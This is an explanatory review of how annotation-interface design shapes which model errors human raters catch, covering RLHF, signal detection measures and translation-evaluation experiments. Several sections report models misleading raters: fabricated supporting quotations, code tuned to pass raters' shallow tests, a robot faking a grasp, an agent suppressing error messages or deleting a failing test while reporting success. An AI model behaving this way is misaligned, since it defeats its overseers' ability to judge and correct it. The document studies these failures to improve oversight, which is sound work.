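# How annotation interface design shapes what human raters can catch

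## What raters see and how catching errors is measured

Companies and researchers who build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or evaluator) reads an answer, summary or program on a screen and records a verdict, such as a yes or no, a score, or a preference for one output over another. What the rater can check depends on the rating interface, meaning everything the tool shows, hides, prompts for and allows, including the on-screen clock. Interface design therefore affects which faults raters miss, but nobody has mapped these effects thoroughly. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from ratings, describes interface design as "more of an art than a science".

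### One item, from prompt to verdict

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about what follows from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The rater's screen showed the question, a reference passage, two possible answers, and a language model's choice of answer with its argument. Answer A was that the publications could improve overall, and answer B was that publishers would end up with more funds. The model wrongly chose B and supported it with fabricated statistical evidence, presented in what looked like quotations from the passage, full of dollar figures.

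The rater had three minutes. Passages in this dataset average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read, so the rater could look up a quotation or two at most. The rater then recorded a confidence that the model was right, on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. The rater agreed with the model and gave the statistics as a reason. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them some incentive to be accurate.

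Developers use verdicts like this one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect ratings of many outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the original model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Approving made-up statistics therefore counts in favor of making them up. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the method as one part of post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. When raters compare two answers, one can win even if both are wrong, because it only has to be judged better than the other.

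Researchers also use ratings to measure models. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how the field evaluates generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out that human judgments serve as the ground truth for testing automatic metrics and as training data for some of them, so a metric can miss the same errors that raters miss. People also audit models by reading a sample of outputs to check whether a model behaves acceptably. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks by developers may fail, since a persuasive wrong answer can convince developers too.

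### What an interface can add

The screen in the journal example was fairly bare. Designers have many things they could add to such a screen, and each could expose a different sort of fault:

- A second answer to the same prompt. One answer gives a dose in milligrams and the other in micrograms, so at least one is wrong.
- Surrounding context. A translated sentence reads well, but the paragraph before it makes clear that the "bank" is a riverbank.
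- A request to highlight each error span, the exact stretch of text that is wrong. A rater going phrase by phrase notices the wrong birth year in an otherwise excellent biography.
- Source links. The answer has a court striking down a law, and the linked ruling upholds it.
- An AI-written critique. A note directs the rater to a column of figures that does not add up.
- A longer time limit. The rater reaches the page that contradicts the summary.
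- A diff, which displays only the lines that a code change adds, removes or alters. One of the removed lines was the password check.
- A way to run the program. It crashes on an empty list.
- An action record, the log of an AI agent's steps. The agent's closing message lists every test as passed, and the log contains the step in which the agent deleted the failing test.

### Honest errors and deceptions

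An honest error occurs wherever the model happens to lack knowledge. Deception, for the purposes of rating, is output that wins approval by leading the rater to a false belief, whether or not the model intends it. In formal work on RLHF, one version is called deceptive inflation, where the rater comes to think that things went better than they did.

Deceptions demand more of the interface than honest errors do because they tend to occur where raters can't check. Honest errors occur regardless of what raters can check, so a fair number are visible. But training on rater approval lowers the model's reward only for errors that raters notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated in what the interface doesn't show.

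Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. Their raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot, raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The new programs were also harder to read. The share of wrong programs that raters approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although raters spent slightly longer on each (558 seconds against 540).

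This training signal imitated a known habit of raters rather than being learned from their verdicts, so the result is a bit less surprising than it sounds. But the pattern also held in the question-answering experiments, which used reward models trained on real human judgments. With a reward model built from public preference votes, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and dated from 2023, so these results don't establish how large the effect is in current systems.

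Raters who have more time or take more care will catch many honest errors, but they may still miss a deception if everything on the screen comes from the model. The invented quotations made the rater's screen look better documented, and a rater who weighed them carefully would only have become more confident. Evidence that the model did not write helps, provided raters can get through it in the time they have.

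### Catch rate, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

In a hypothetical example, a rater judges 100 answers, of which 20 are faulty. The rater flags 12 of the faulty answers and 8 of the 80 good ones.

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the rater marks as faulty, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The miss rate is the remainder, 40%. Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate" because they count an approval as a positive. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the rater marks as faulty, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 84%, which is only 4 percentage points higher than a rater would score by approving everything without reading.

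The catch rate alone is not enough either, since a rater can raise it to 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, provides separate measures of how well a rater can tell good answers from faulty ones and how willing the rater is to object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. In this theory, each answer leaves the rater with some impression of wrongness, which varies from answer to answer but is stronger on average for faulty ones. The rater objects whenever the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

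Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from faulty answers and the average from good ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. z(50%) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative values. For this rater, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which makes d′ about 1.5. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart. The threshold is half the sum of the two z-scores, with the sign reversed. Here it is 0.51, and a positive value means the rater is reluctant to object.

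One redesign of the screen might only add a banner warning that many answers contain errors, while another might put the relevant source passage beside each answer.

| Screen | Faulty answers caught | Good answers flagged | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 84% | 1.5 |
| Warning banner | 16 of 20 (80%) | about 19 of 80 (24%) | 77% | 1.5 |
| Source passage | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 88% | 2.1 |

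Both redesigns raise the catch rate to 80%, so a study that reported only catches would show no difference between them. But the banner only lowers the rater's threshold for flagging an answer, which adds about eleven false alarms along with the four extra catches. The source passage makes faulty answers look more different from good ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, raise the same problem in research on sustained attention, where a falling detection rate could reflect either weaker discrimination or more caution. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a real parallel to the banner from jury research, in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

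The banner might still be worth having, although a lower threshold for objecting isn't evidence that the rater can see more. If a missed fault does far more harm than a needless objection, a lower threshold is the right policy, even if accuracy falls below that of the rater who never reads.

The main measures in Wen and colleagues' study include the miss rate but not the false alarm rate, so they do not yield a d′. Raters did not know which model had written an output, so they had little reason to apply different thresholds to the two models. A loss of discrimination is therefore more likely than a shift in threshold, though persuasive writing presumably led raters to accept more of the correct answers too.

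d′ is independent of the rater's threshold only if impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for good and faulty outputs. Researchers can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. The formula also fails when a rater catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction: add half a count to the catches and to the false alarms, and one to each total. When the totals are unequal, this correction can distort d′. In the 100-answer example, it would give the rater who approves everything a d′ of about 0.5, because half a count is a larger share of 21 than of 81.

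Small samples are a more common problem. If raters catch 12 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the increase from 12 to 16 could be luck. Rare errors make this problem worse, and people also tend to miss a larger share of them.

Side-by-side rating largely avoids the threshold. When a rater must pick the better of two answers and one is faulty, the share of correct picks measures sensitivity directly, provided the rater does not favor one side of the screen. Under the assumptions above, a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to about 86% correct picks and a d′ of 2.1 to about 93%. However, raters cannot report that both answers are bad.

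### Gold labels and seeded errors

All of these rates require knowing which outputs are faulty. Researchers score a rater's judgment against a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. In Wen and colleagues' study, three to five people working without a time limit decided the gold labels for reading questions. For programs, the labels came from unit tests, 34 per problem on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Either kind of label can be wrong. If a program has a bug that none of the tests catches, a rater who spots it is scored as raising a false alarm.

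Researchers can also measure error catching with seeded errors, which they insert on purpose so that they know exactly what there was to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts in Taiwan scored teaching videos, first on their own and then with an AI's scores in view. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, altering no more than three of the ten scores for any video. The altered scores looked like all the others. The experts had been told that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Eighty correct, unaltered AI scores served as the comparison set, which let the study count false alarms as well as caught errors.

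Planted errors may differ from natural ones. Gehrmann and colleagues report that artificial errors rarely match those that real summarization models make, so automatic metrics trained on artificial errors may not carry over to real systems. Human catch rates on planted errors may likewise not carry over to natural ones. *EduPanel* also left out cases where the experts' consensus was unclear, which keeps the labels clean but probably makes the errors easier than average to catch.

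### Why agreement does not show that errors were caught

Gold labels are expensive, and many projects check quality by measuring whether raters agree with one another, which Gehrmann and colleagues call the most common way to demonstrate that ratings are good enough. But agreement only measures consistency, and two raters who approve all 100 answers agree perfectly while catching no errors. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, raters who see the same screen all lack whatever information it leaves out. They may also share habits, and Gehrmann and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and so may inflate agreement.

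Statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance, a correction that matters a good deal when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio use an example in which 95% of items belong to one category, so two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of language models on Persian idioms and proverbs, shows the effect of the correction. On one task, two native speakers agreed on 94.0% of the labels for Qwen3-235B's outputs and 91.5% for GPT-4.1's. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen's fabrications being more blatant and so easier to agree on. That is plausible, but kappa reverses the order, with 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1.

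Agreement measures that correct for chance, such as kappa, cannot detect errors that both raters miss. If two raters flag the same 12 of 20 faulty answers and wrongly flag the same eight good ones, kappa is 1, even though both missed eight faulty answers.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three annotators marked errors in text that models had written from structured data. Their agreement on incorrect facts was high when the researchers compared whole systems, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement on "misleading" passages was near zero. The paper attributes this to subjectivity, but one annotator may also have noticed that a passage was misleading when the other two did not. The agreement score can't distinguish between these explanations.

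## Formal models of what a rater cannot see or will not check

A rater can miss a fault because the evidence is not on the screen or because it takes too much effort to examine. These problems need different remedies, since extra time is no use to a rater whose tool never displays a deleted file, and a more complete log is little use to a rater who has one minute to read 4,000 lines. Researchers have modeled the two problems separately, using reinforcement learning theory for missing evidence and behavioral economics for evidence that people leave unread.

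### The robot hand

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds per comparison. OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a failure that later theory papers cite. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

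From that angle, a hand around the object looked much the same as a hand in front of it, so more careful raters would probably have made the same mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the display, which made depth easier to judge. The announcement says this addressed the problem but gives no figures.

Torque, the twisting force at a robot's joints, is another quantity that raters can't see in a video. The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer still cares whether an agent deleted a file, even if the developer can't show raters whether it did.

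### From hidden states to misleading ratings

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general model of rating with missing evidence. It works as follows:

1. A run of the agent passes through a sequence of states. A state is everything about the environment at one moment, including files and processes that the rater never sees.
2. Each run has a true return, the total reward that the rater would give it with full knowledge of those states.
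3. The rater receives only observations, such as the lines of a log. Different runs can produce identical observations.
4. From the observations, the rater forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each run that might have produced them.
5. The apparent return is the average of the true returns of those runs, weighted by the rater's belief.

When comparing two runs, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the gap is larger:

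P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (apparent return of A − apparent return of B)))

Here β sets how consistent the rater is. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if they came from true returns. If each state always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF therefore favors the policy (rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent return.

In this idealized model, raters know exactly what they value and average over the possibilities without error, so all the problems come from missing evidence and wrong guesses about it.

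A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the gap in the other direction. Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives the policy's errors. Lang and colleagues then define two failures relative to a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher average apparent return.
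- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower average true return.

Overjustification is a failure even though it corrects a mistake in the rater's view. In the paper's example, a doctoral student has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The adviser is better informed, but planning would have been a better use of the hour.

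The main theorem is that if training on ratings produces a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because apparent return equals true return plus overestimation minus underestimation. A worse policy can look better only if raters overestimate it more than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

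### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent's task is to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs use the card. The rater sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, which logs success or failure, or add a command that discards error messages. It can also stop after installing the drivers.

Installing the drivers earns the agent 1 point, and getting CUDA to work earns another 10. A failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure carries a further penalty, set here at 1 point. A rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped early or hidden a failure.

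| What happened | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | None | 1 | −2 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, open logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5, an average overestimate of 1.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

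The rater in this example is already quite suspicious and marks the silent log down, but silence still looks better than an error message. The rater here would have to be more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure before open logging scored higher. The general threshold is 5/(5 + penalty), so the more a rater penalizes concealment, the less suspicious they need to be. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, the agents switched behavior where the formula predicted.

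Instructions can also affect how suspicious raters are. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only events they saw in the clip. That is sensible for short videos of robots, but a rater who applied it to this log would treat silence as though nothing had happened, and hiding errors would look worth 6.0.

But making raters more suspicious does not always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Suppose also that the rater is 90% sure that silence means concealment. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater estimates its value at −4.4. The result is overjustification, in which training favors an open attempt at the installation, worth −2.5 on average, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than an unexplained gap.

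In another example, an agent can install NumPy, a Python library, using an installer that prints nothing when it succeeds. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for an unwanted long log, the critical level of trust is 30%. Above that, the rater gives silence so much credit that the agent does best by not attempting the installation. Below it, the agent does best by producing the long log. No level of trust leads the agent to install quietly, which is the right behavior. A one-line success message would fix this and would be much easier than adjusting how much raters trust the agent.

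### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer who knew what raters believed could reinterpret their ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples. Training reached the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. Lang and colleagues call this problem ambiguity, and collecting more ratings does not remove it.

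The correction also requires the rater's probability for every possible history, which is hopeless for a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling features instead, such as "the ball was grasped":

true value = sum of (how strongly each feature is present × how much the rater likes it)

rating = sum of (how strongly the rater believes each feature is present × how much the rater likes it)

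In the robot example, the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball and gave a high rating. A system that accounted for this belief would infer that the rater likes grasping and would give no credit to the run in which the hand was only in front of the ball.

The method requires knowing which features the rater thinks in terms of, how strongly each is present in every actual run, and how strongly the rater believes each is present after any given observation. The only remaining unknown is how much the rater likes each feature. The second requirement is demanding. In a simulator, a program can test whether the hand touches the ball, but if the feature is "this proof is correct", most of the original problem remains. Lang and Forré accept that the method is useful only where the belief model is easier to know than the rater's values.

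Under these assumptions, the ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations the rater believes in across all observations can be scaled and added to produce every combination that actually occurs. For example, a rater who always believes that a firm grasp and a steady arm go together reveals only their combined value. One clip that the rater believes shows a steady arm without a firm grasp would separate the two values. The rater's beliefs can be wrong, as long as they vary enough and the system knows them.

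Nobody has a list of a rater's features, so Lang and Forré also show that a substitute is enough if a linear map converts its features into the rater's in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model. The paper is theoretical, and it is an open question whether this would work with real raters.

Their framework also allows for a rater who sees the whole run and still misjudges it. But it takes the mistaken belief as given and does not explain why someone would not read the available evidence.

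### When a check is worth the rater's time

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat accepting an AI's answer as a choice, though perhaps not a conscious one. In their model, people weigh the effort of solving the problem or checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking takes too much effort, they accept the answer.

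In a constructed example, a rater's time is worth $0.30 a minute, and the rater suspects a 10% chance that an answer contains an error. A check would find an existing error 80% of the time. Finding it is worth $1.50, which is the gap between the pay for a right and a wrong verdict in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The expected benefit of checking is:

0.10 × 0.80 × $1.50 = $0.12

A two-minute search through the source costs $0.60 of the rater's time, so the check is not worth doing. A link that opens at the cited passage cuts the check to 15 seconds, or $0.075, which makes it worth doing.

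With these figures, no check longer than 24 seconds is worthwhile. The two-minute search would be worthwhile only if the rater suspected a 50% chance of error or the developer raised the value of a catch to $7.50, and shortening the check is probably cheaper.

A persuasive wrong answer lowers the rater's suspicion. If suspicion falls to 5%, the check is worth only $0.06, and the rater does not click the link. This is one way that training a model against hurried raters could raise approval without improving the answers. The model might also cite a passage that looks supportive but leaves out the problem. If that halves the chance of finding the error, the value of the check again falls to $0.06, but a rater who does not know this will click anyway and be reassured.

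### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 paid online participants, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in 20% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The researchers measured how often participants accepted wrong suggestions. They call this over-reliance, but it is the miss rate, since it does not compare participants' results with how they would have done without the AI.

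In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted route lowered the miss rate. The estimated effect was 1.74 in the statistical model's units, not percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. In small mazes (10 by 10), highlighting the route made no clear difference, as the researchers had predicted, because those mazes were easy to solve anyway.

They had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes (25 by 25), but the data did not show one. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be right, but the theory does not specify in advance how hard a maze must be, so the same explanation could fit almost any null result.

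The comparison most relevant to interface design changed only the format of the information. Participants who received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted route. In an exploratory analysis, they did no better than those who saw no route. In another exploratory test, the part of the route beyond an illegal wall crossing appeared in blue. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people.

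Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned a bonus of $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. In a further experiment, people gave up about two cents more pay per maze to get the AI's route as a highlighted path than as written directions, which suggests that they noticed the difference in effort.

### Why some explanations make checking easier

Many experiments have found that explanations do not help people spot an AI's mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments and examines whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. By Fok and Weld's classification, explanations allowed verification in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. In the other 24, the pair did better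 only three times, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without the explanation had the same effect.

The split is very clean, perhaps because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing the results. One of the five successes is also the maze study, so it is not separate evidence. Still, their examples make the distinction clear, even between explanations in the same format. If a model highlights the words that led it to call a movie review positive, the reader learns what influenced the model but still has to read the review. If it highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography of Einstein, the highlighted text settles where he was born.

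Verification can also be one-sided, able to confirm a claim but not refute it. A valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but a proposed path that goes through a wall does not prove that the exit is unreachable. Similarly, a cited passage can confirm a claim, but if the passage fails to support the claim, the claim may still be true.

Fok and Weld also question calling reliance inappropriate whenever someone accepts a wrong answer. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what was known at the time. By that standard, the rater who skips the two-minute search may have acted sensibly even when the answer turns out to be wrong. A developer who finds many such misses should look at the layout and the pay before blaming raters for carelessness.

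### What the models predict for each feature

None of these papers analyzes the features of a rating tool, so the predictions below extend their reasoning. In the model of missing evidence, a feature helps if it makes good and bad outputs look different to the rater. In the cost-benefit account, a feature helps if it makes a useful check quicker or more rewarding.

| Feature | Effect on missing evidence | Effect on the cost of checking |
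|---|---|---|
| Second answer | Disagreement reveals that something is wrong, but shared errors stay hidden | More to read, though the differences suggest where to look |
| Surrounding context | Exposes errors that depend on the added text | Small benefit if the relevant part is hard to find |
| Error marking | None | Objecting takes more work, so hurried raters may object less |
| Source links | Add evidence that the model did not write, but only from sources it chose to cite | Large saving if the link opens at the passage, small if it opens a long document |
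| AI-written critique | Helps if it brings in new evidence | Less searching, but raters may stop looking for faults it leaves out |
| Longer time limit | None | Allows long checks without making them worthwhile |
| Diff | Hides unchanged code, and with it any conflict between old and new lines | Less to read |
| Way to run the program | Shows behavior on the inputs that the rater tries | Cheap for simple failures, expensive for rare ones |
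| Action record | Can expose a false final report, if the record is complete | High if the record is long |

Some interface features reduce one of these problems but worsen the other. An action record shows raters steps that would otherwise be hidden, but they may not read the evidence if the record has thousands of lines. If raters reward reassuring detail, overjustification could make this worse by leading the agent to produce longer records. Diffs give raters less to read, but they do so by removing evidence. The two accounts disagree most about time limits. Extra time can't reveal missing evidence, but it may help a great deal if the deadline stopped raters from making a check they already thought worthwhile.

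### Where real raters may differ

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not hold probabilities over complete histories or calculate expected returns. Their model also has a single rater whose beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. Real raters who discover one hidden failure may distrust every log that shows no errors for a while, and a project with many raters will include both trusting and suspicious ones. The theorem concerns what unlimited ratings would favor. Actual training stops earlier, and an agent may never learn to discard error messages, so the theorem does not predict how often deceptive inflation occurs.

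In the cost-benefit account, a rater's decision to check depends on how often they think the model is wrong. The maze participants had practice rounds with feedback, which gave them some basis for an estimate. A rater who never learns which verdicts were right has much less basis for one, and a rater who assumes a 2% error rate when the real rate is 20% will skip checks that were worth making.

The benefit of catching an error is also hard to determine. A rater paid a flat fee may gain nothing from finding one, in which case the account predicts no checking. Conscientious people check anyway, for reasons that a calculation in dollars leaves out. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that some participants enjoyed the mazes.

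Mazes are also unusually easy to verify, because anyone can recognize a line that goes through a wall. A rater who opens a court ruling at the right paragraph may still not understand that it contradicts the answer, or may misread it and reject a correct answer. The constructed example counts only the benefit of finding real errors. If checks also lead to false alarms, they are less useful than calculated, and the difference is probably largest for raters without the relevant expertise.

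## Experiments on side-by-side comparison, context and error marking

Machine translation is the best-studied case, because professionals have rated the same texts in several interfaces. Researchers have judged translations at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, since 2006, and the organizers have often changed the rating form. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces these changes. Raters first scored meaning and fluency separately, then switched to ranking translations in 2008 and to scoring them from 0 to 100 in 2017. Since 2021, a parallel track has asked experts to mark individual errors. Many of the translations and ratings are public, so later teams can show the same texts to raters in a new interface. Translation raters can usually also check the output against the source text, which the model did not write.

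### One translation at a time, or two

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three screens for rating translations. On the first, raters saw one translation and marked its errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted each error, chose a category such as accuracy or style, and called the error major if it significantly changed the meaning and minor otherwise. On the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. On the third, they also saw two translations but only rated which was better, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Raters could read the surrounding text on all three.

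The texts were 377 news passages translated from Chinese to English and 104 longer ones translated from English to German. For each language pair, the researchers picked five pairs of translation systems that were close in quality, which made the comparisons hard. Eight professional translators worked on Chinese-English and ten on English-German, all experienced with MQM. Three raters judged each translation, and the same three did so on every screen.

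| Measure | Languages | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which translation is better | Chinese-English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| | English-German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations | Chinese-English | 27% | 68% | – |
| | English-German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties | Chinese-English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
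| | English-German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. It rose on both side-by-side screens, but it rose by much only for English-German with error marking, where it was still low at 0.36.

The researchers also measured how consistently raters marked errors in wording that appeared in both translations. When Chinese-English raters saw one translation at a time and marked such an error in one, they marked it in the other in only 27% of cases. This inconsistency makes equally flawed translations appear different, which probably explains why ties were so rare on that screen.

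However, about half of the improvement also appeared between translations that the raters had never seen side by side. For those, consistency rose from 27% to 47% in Chinese-English and from 46% to 64% in English-German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' standards in general. Practice could also explain the rise. The raters had marked the single translations in 2023, for a different project, and used the two side-by-side screens in 2024. By then they had already judged these translations once, and they were also working on other jobs. The experiment can't separate the effect of the screen from that of the extra year.

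Raters marked more major accuracy errors side by side than in the single view, but only in Chinese-English. This result comes closest to measuring the share of errors that raters catch. Part of the increase came from relabeling, since raters had marked some of the same spans as terminology or style errors in the single view. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that raters had not marked at all in the single view. They suggest that accuracy is the harder problem between distant languages, while fluency matters more between English and German.

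Without gold labels, an extra mark could be a real error caught or a false alarm. Raters don't seem to have become more willing to mark errors in general when working side by side, since the average Chinese-English rater marked 2,642 errors that way and 2,936 one at a time. Those averages include one rater who marked far more errors than the others on the side-by-side screen. Song and colleagues excluded that rater's passages from their main results, which reduced the Chinese-English set from 377 passages to 220. Including those passages hardly changes the consistency figures.

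In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what raters catch. Expert linguists marked the errors in 600 English-Russian translations to provide gold labels. Native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation also marked errors, either one translation at a time or with two translations of the same source available. They found 31.8% of the experts' errors when they saw one translation and 39.3% when they had two. The share of their marks that matched an expert's was about the same (46.4% and 47.1%), so they caught more errors without becoming less precise. Comparison also took slightly less time, about 1,625 hours per 10,000 translations against 1,717.

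These gold labels are uncertain, because one expert found only 46.8% of the errors that another had marked. The experts also worked with two translations available, so their marks may favor raters who saw two as well. The result is still better evidence than a rise in agreement, and it is in the same direction as the Chinese-English result.

Popov and colleagues also tested large language models as judges, and side-by-side display affected them differently from people. Gemini 3 Flash found 38.9% of the errors that experts had marked when it received one translation at a time, but 32.5% when it received two together. The share of its marks that matched an expert's rose from 49.1% to 53.7%. The other two models also became more precise but missed more errors. With side-by-side display, all three were better at picking the more accurate and the more fluent translation. Perhaps a model that receives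 two translations focuses on the differences between them and reports fewer other errors, but the experiment does not test that. A developer who tests a rating screen on AI judges could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how it affects people.

### Single sentences and whole documents

Raters can find errors in a translation by comparing it with another translation or by reading the next paragraph. Translation researchers learned this from a dispute over whether machine translation had become as good as human translation. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their Chinese-English system had reached parity with professional translators, based on ratings of single sentences.

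Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators. Four raters judged which version better expressed the meaning of the Chinese text, and another four, who did not see it, judged which was better English. Each rater compared translations of isolated sentences and of whole news articles.

When raters judged meaning in single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they judged meaning in whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37.0% of the time and the human translation 52.0%. For fluency, raters already favored the human translation in single sentences, and their preference for the machine translation fell from 31.7% to 22.0% when they judged whole articles.

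Raters also had more text to judge when they compared articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The extra text alone should have strengthened their preference on single sentences, which was slightly for the machine. In one article about a phone app, the machine translation called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", any of which might seem acceptable in a sentence by itself.

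A follow-up paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), gives an even clearer example. An article from Hong Kong mentions the same festival in two consecutive sentences. The machine translated the festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A rater who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has little reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

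These experiments are small, and the researchers had to discard the sentence ratings of half the raters because those raters had also seen the articles the sentences came from. The machine also translated each sentence separately, which made inconsistent names likely. Current systems can process whole documents and presumably make this mistake less often. But whatever the system, raters need to see both passages to catch a conflict between them.

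From 2019, WMT gave raters access to the surrounding document. That year's English-Czech results, which the follow-up cites, suggest that how raters use the context also matters. The gap between human and machine scores was 11–22% when raters scored isolated passages, 24% when they scored passages with the document available, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

Current practice resembles the middle option. In the interface that Kocmi and colleagues describe, raters see the whole document but mark and score it one passage at a time. Popov and colleagues call this format and MQM the de facto standards at WMT. Raters can notice that the festival's name changes between passages, but because they still judge each passage in turn, they are not required to compare them.

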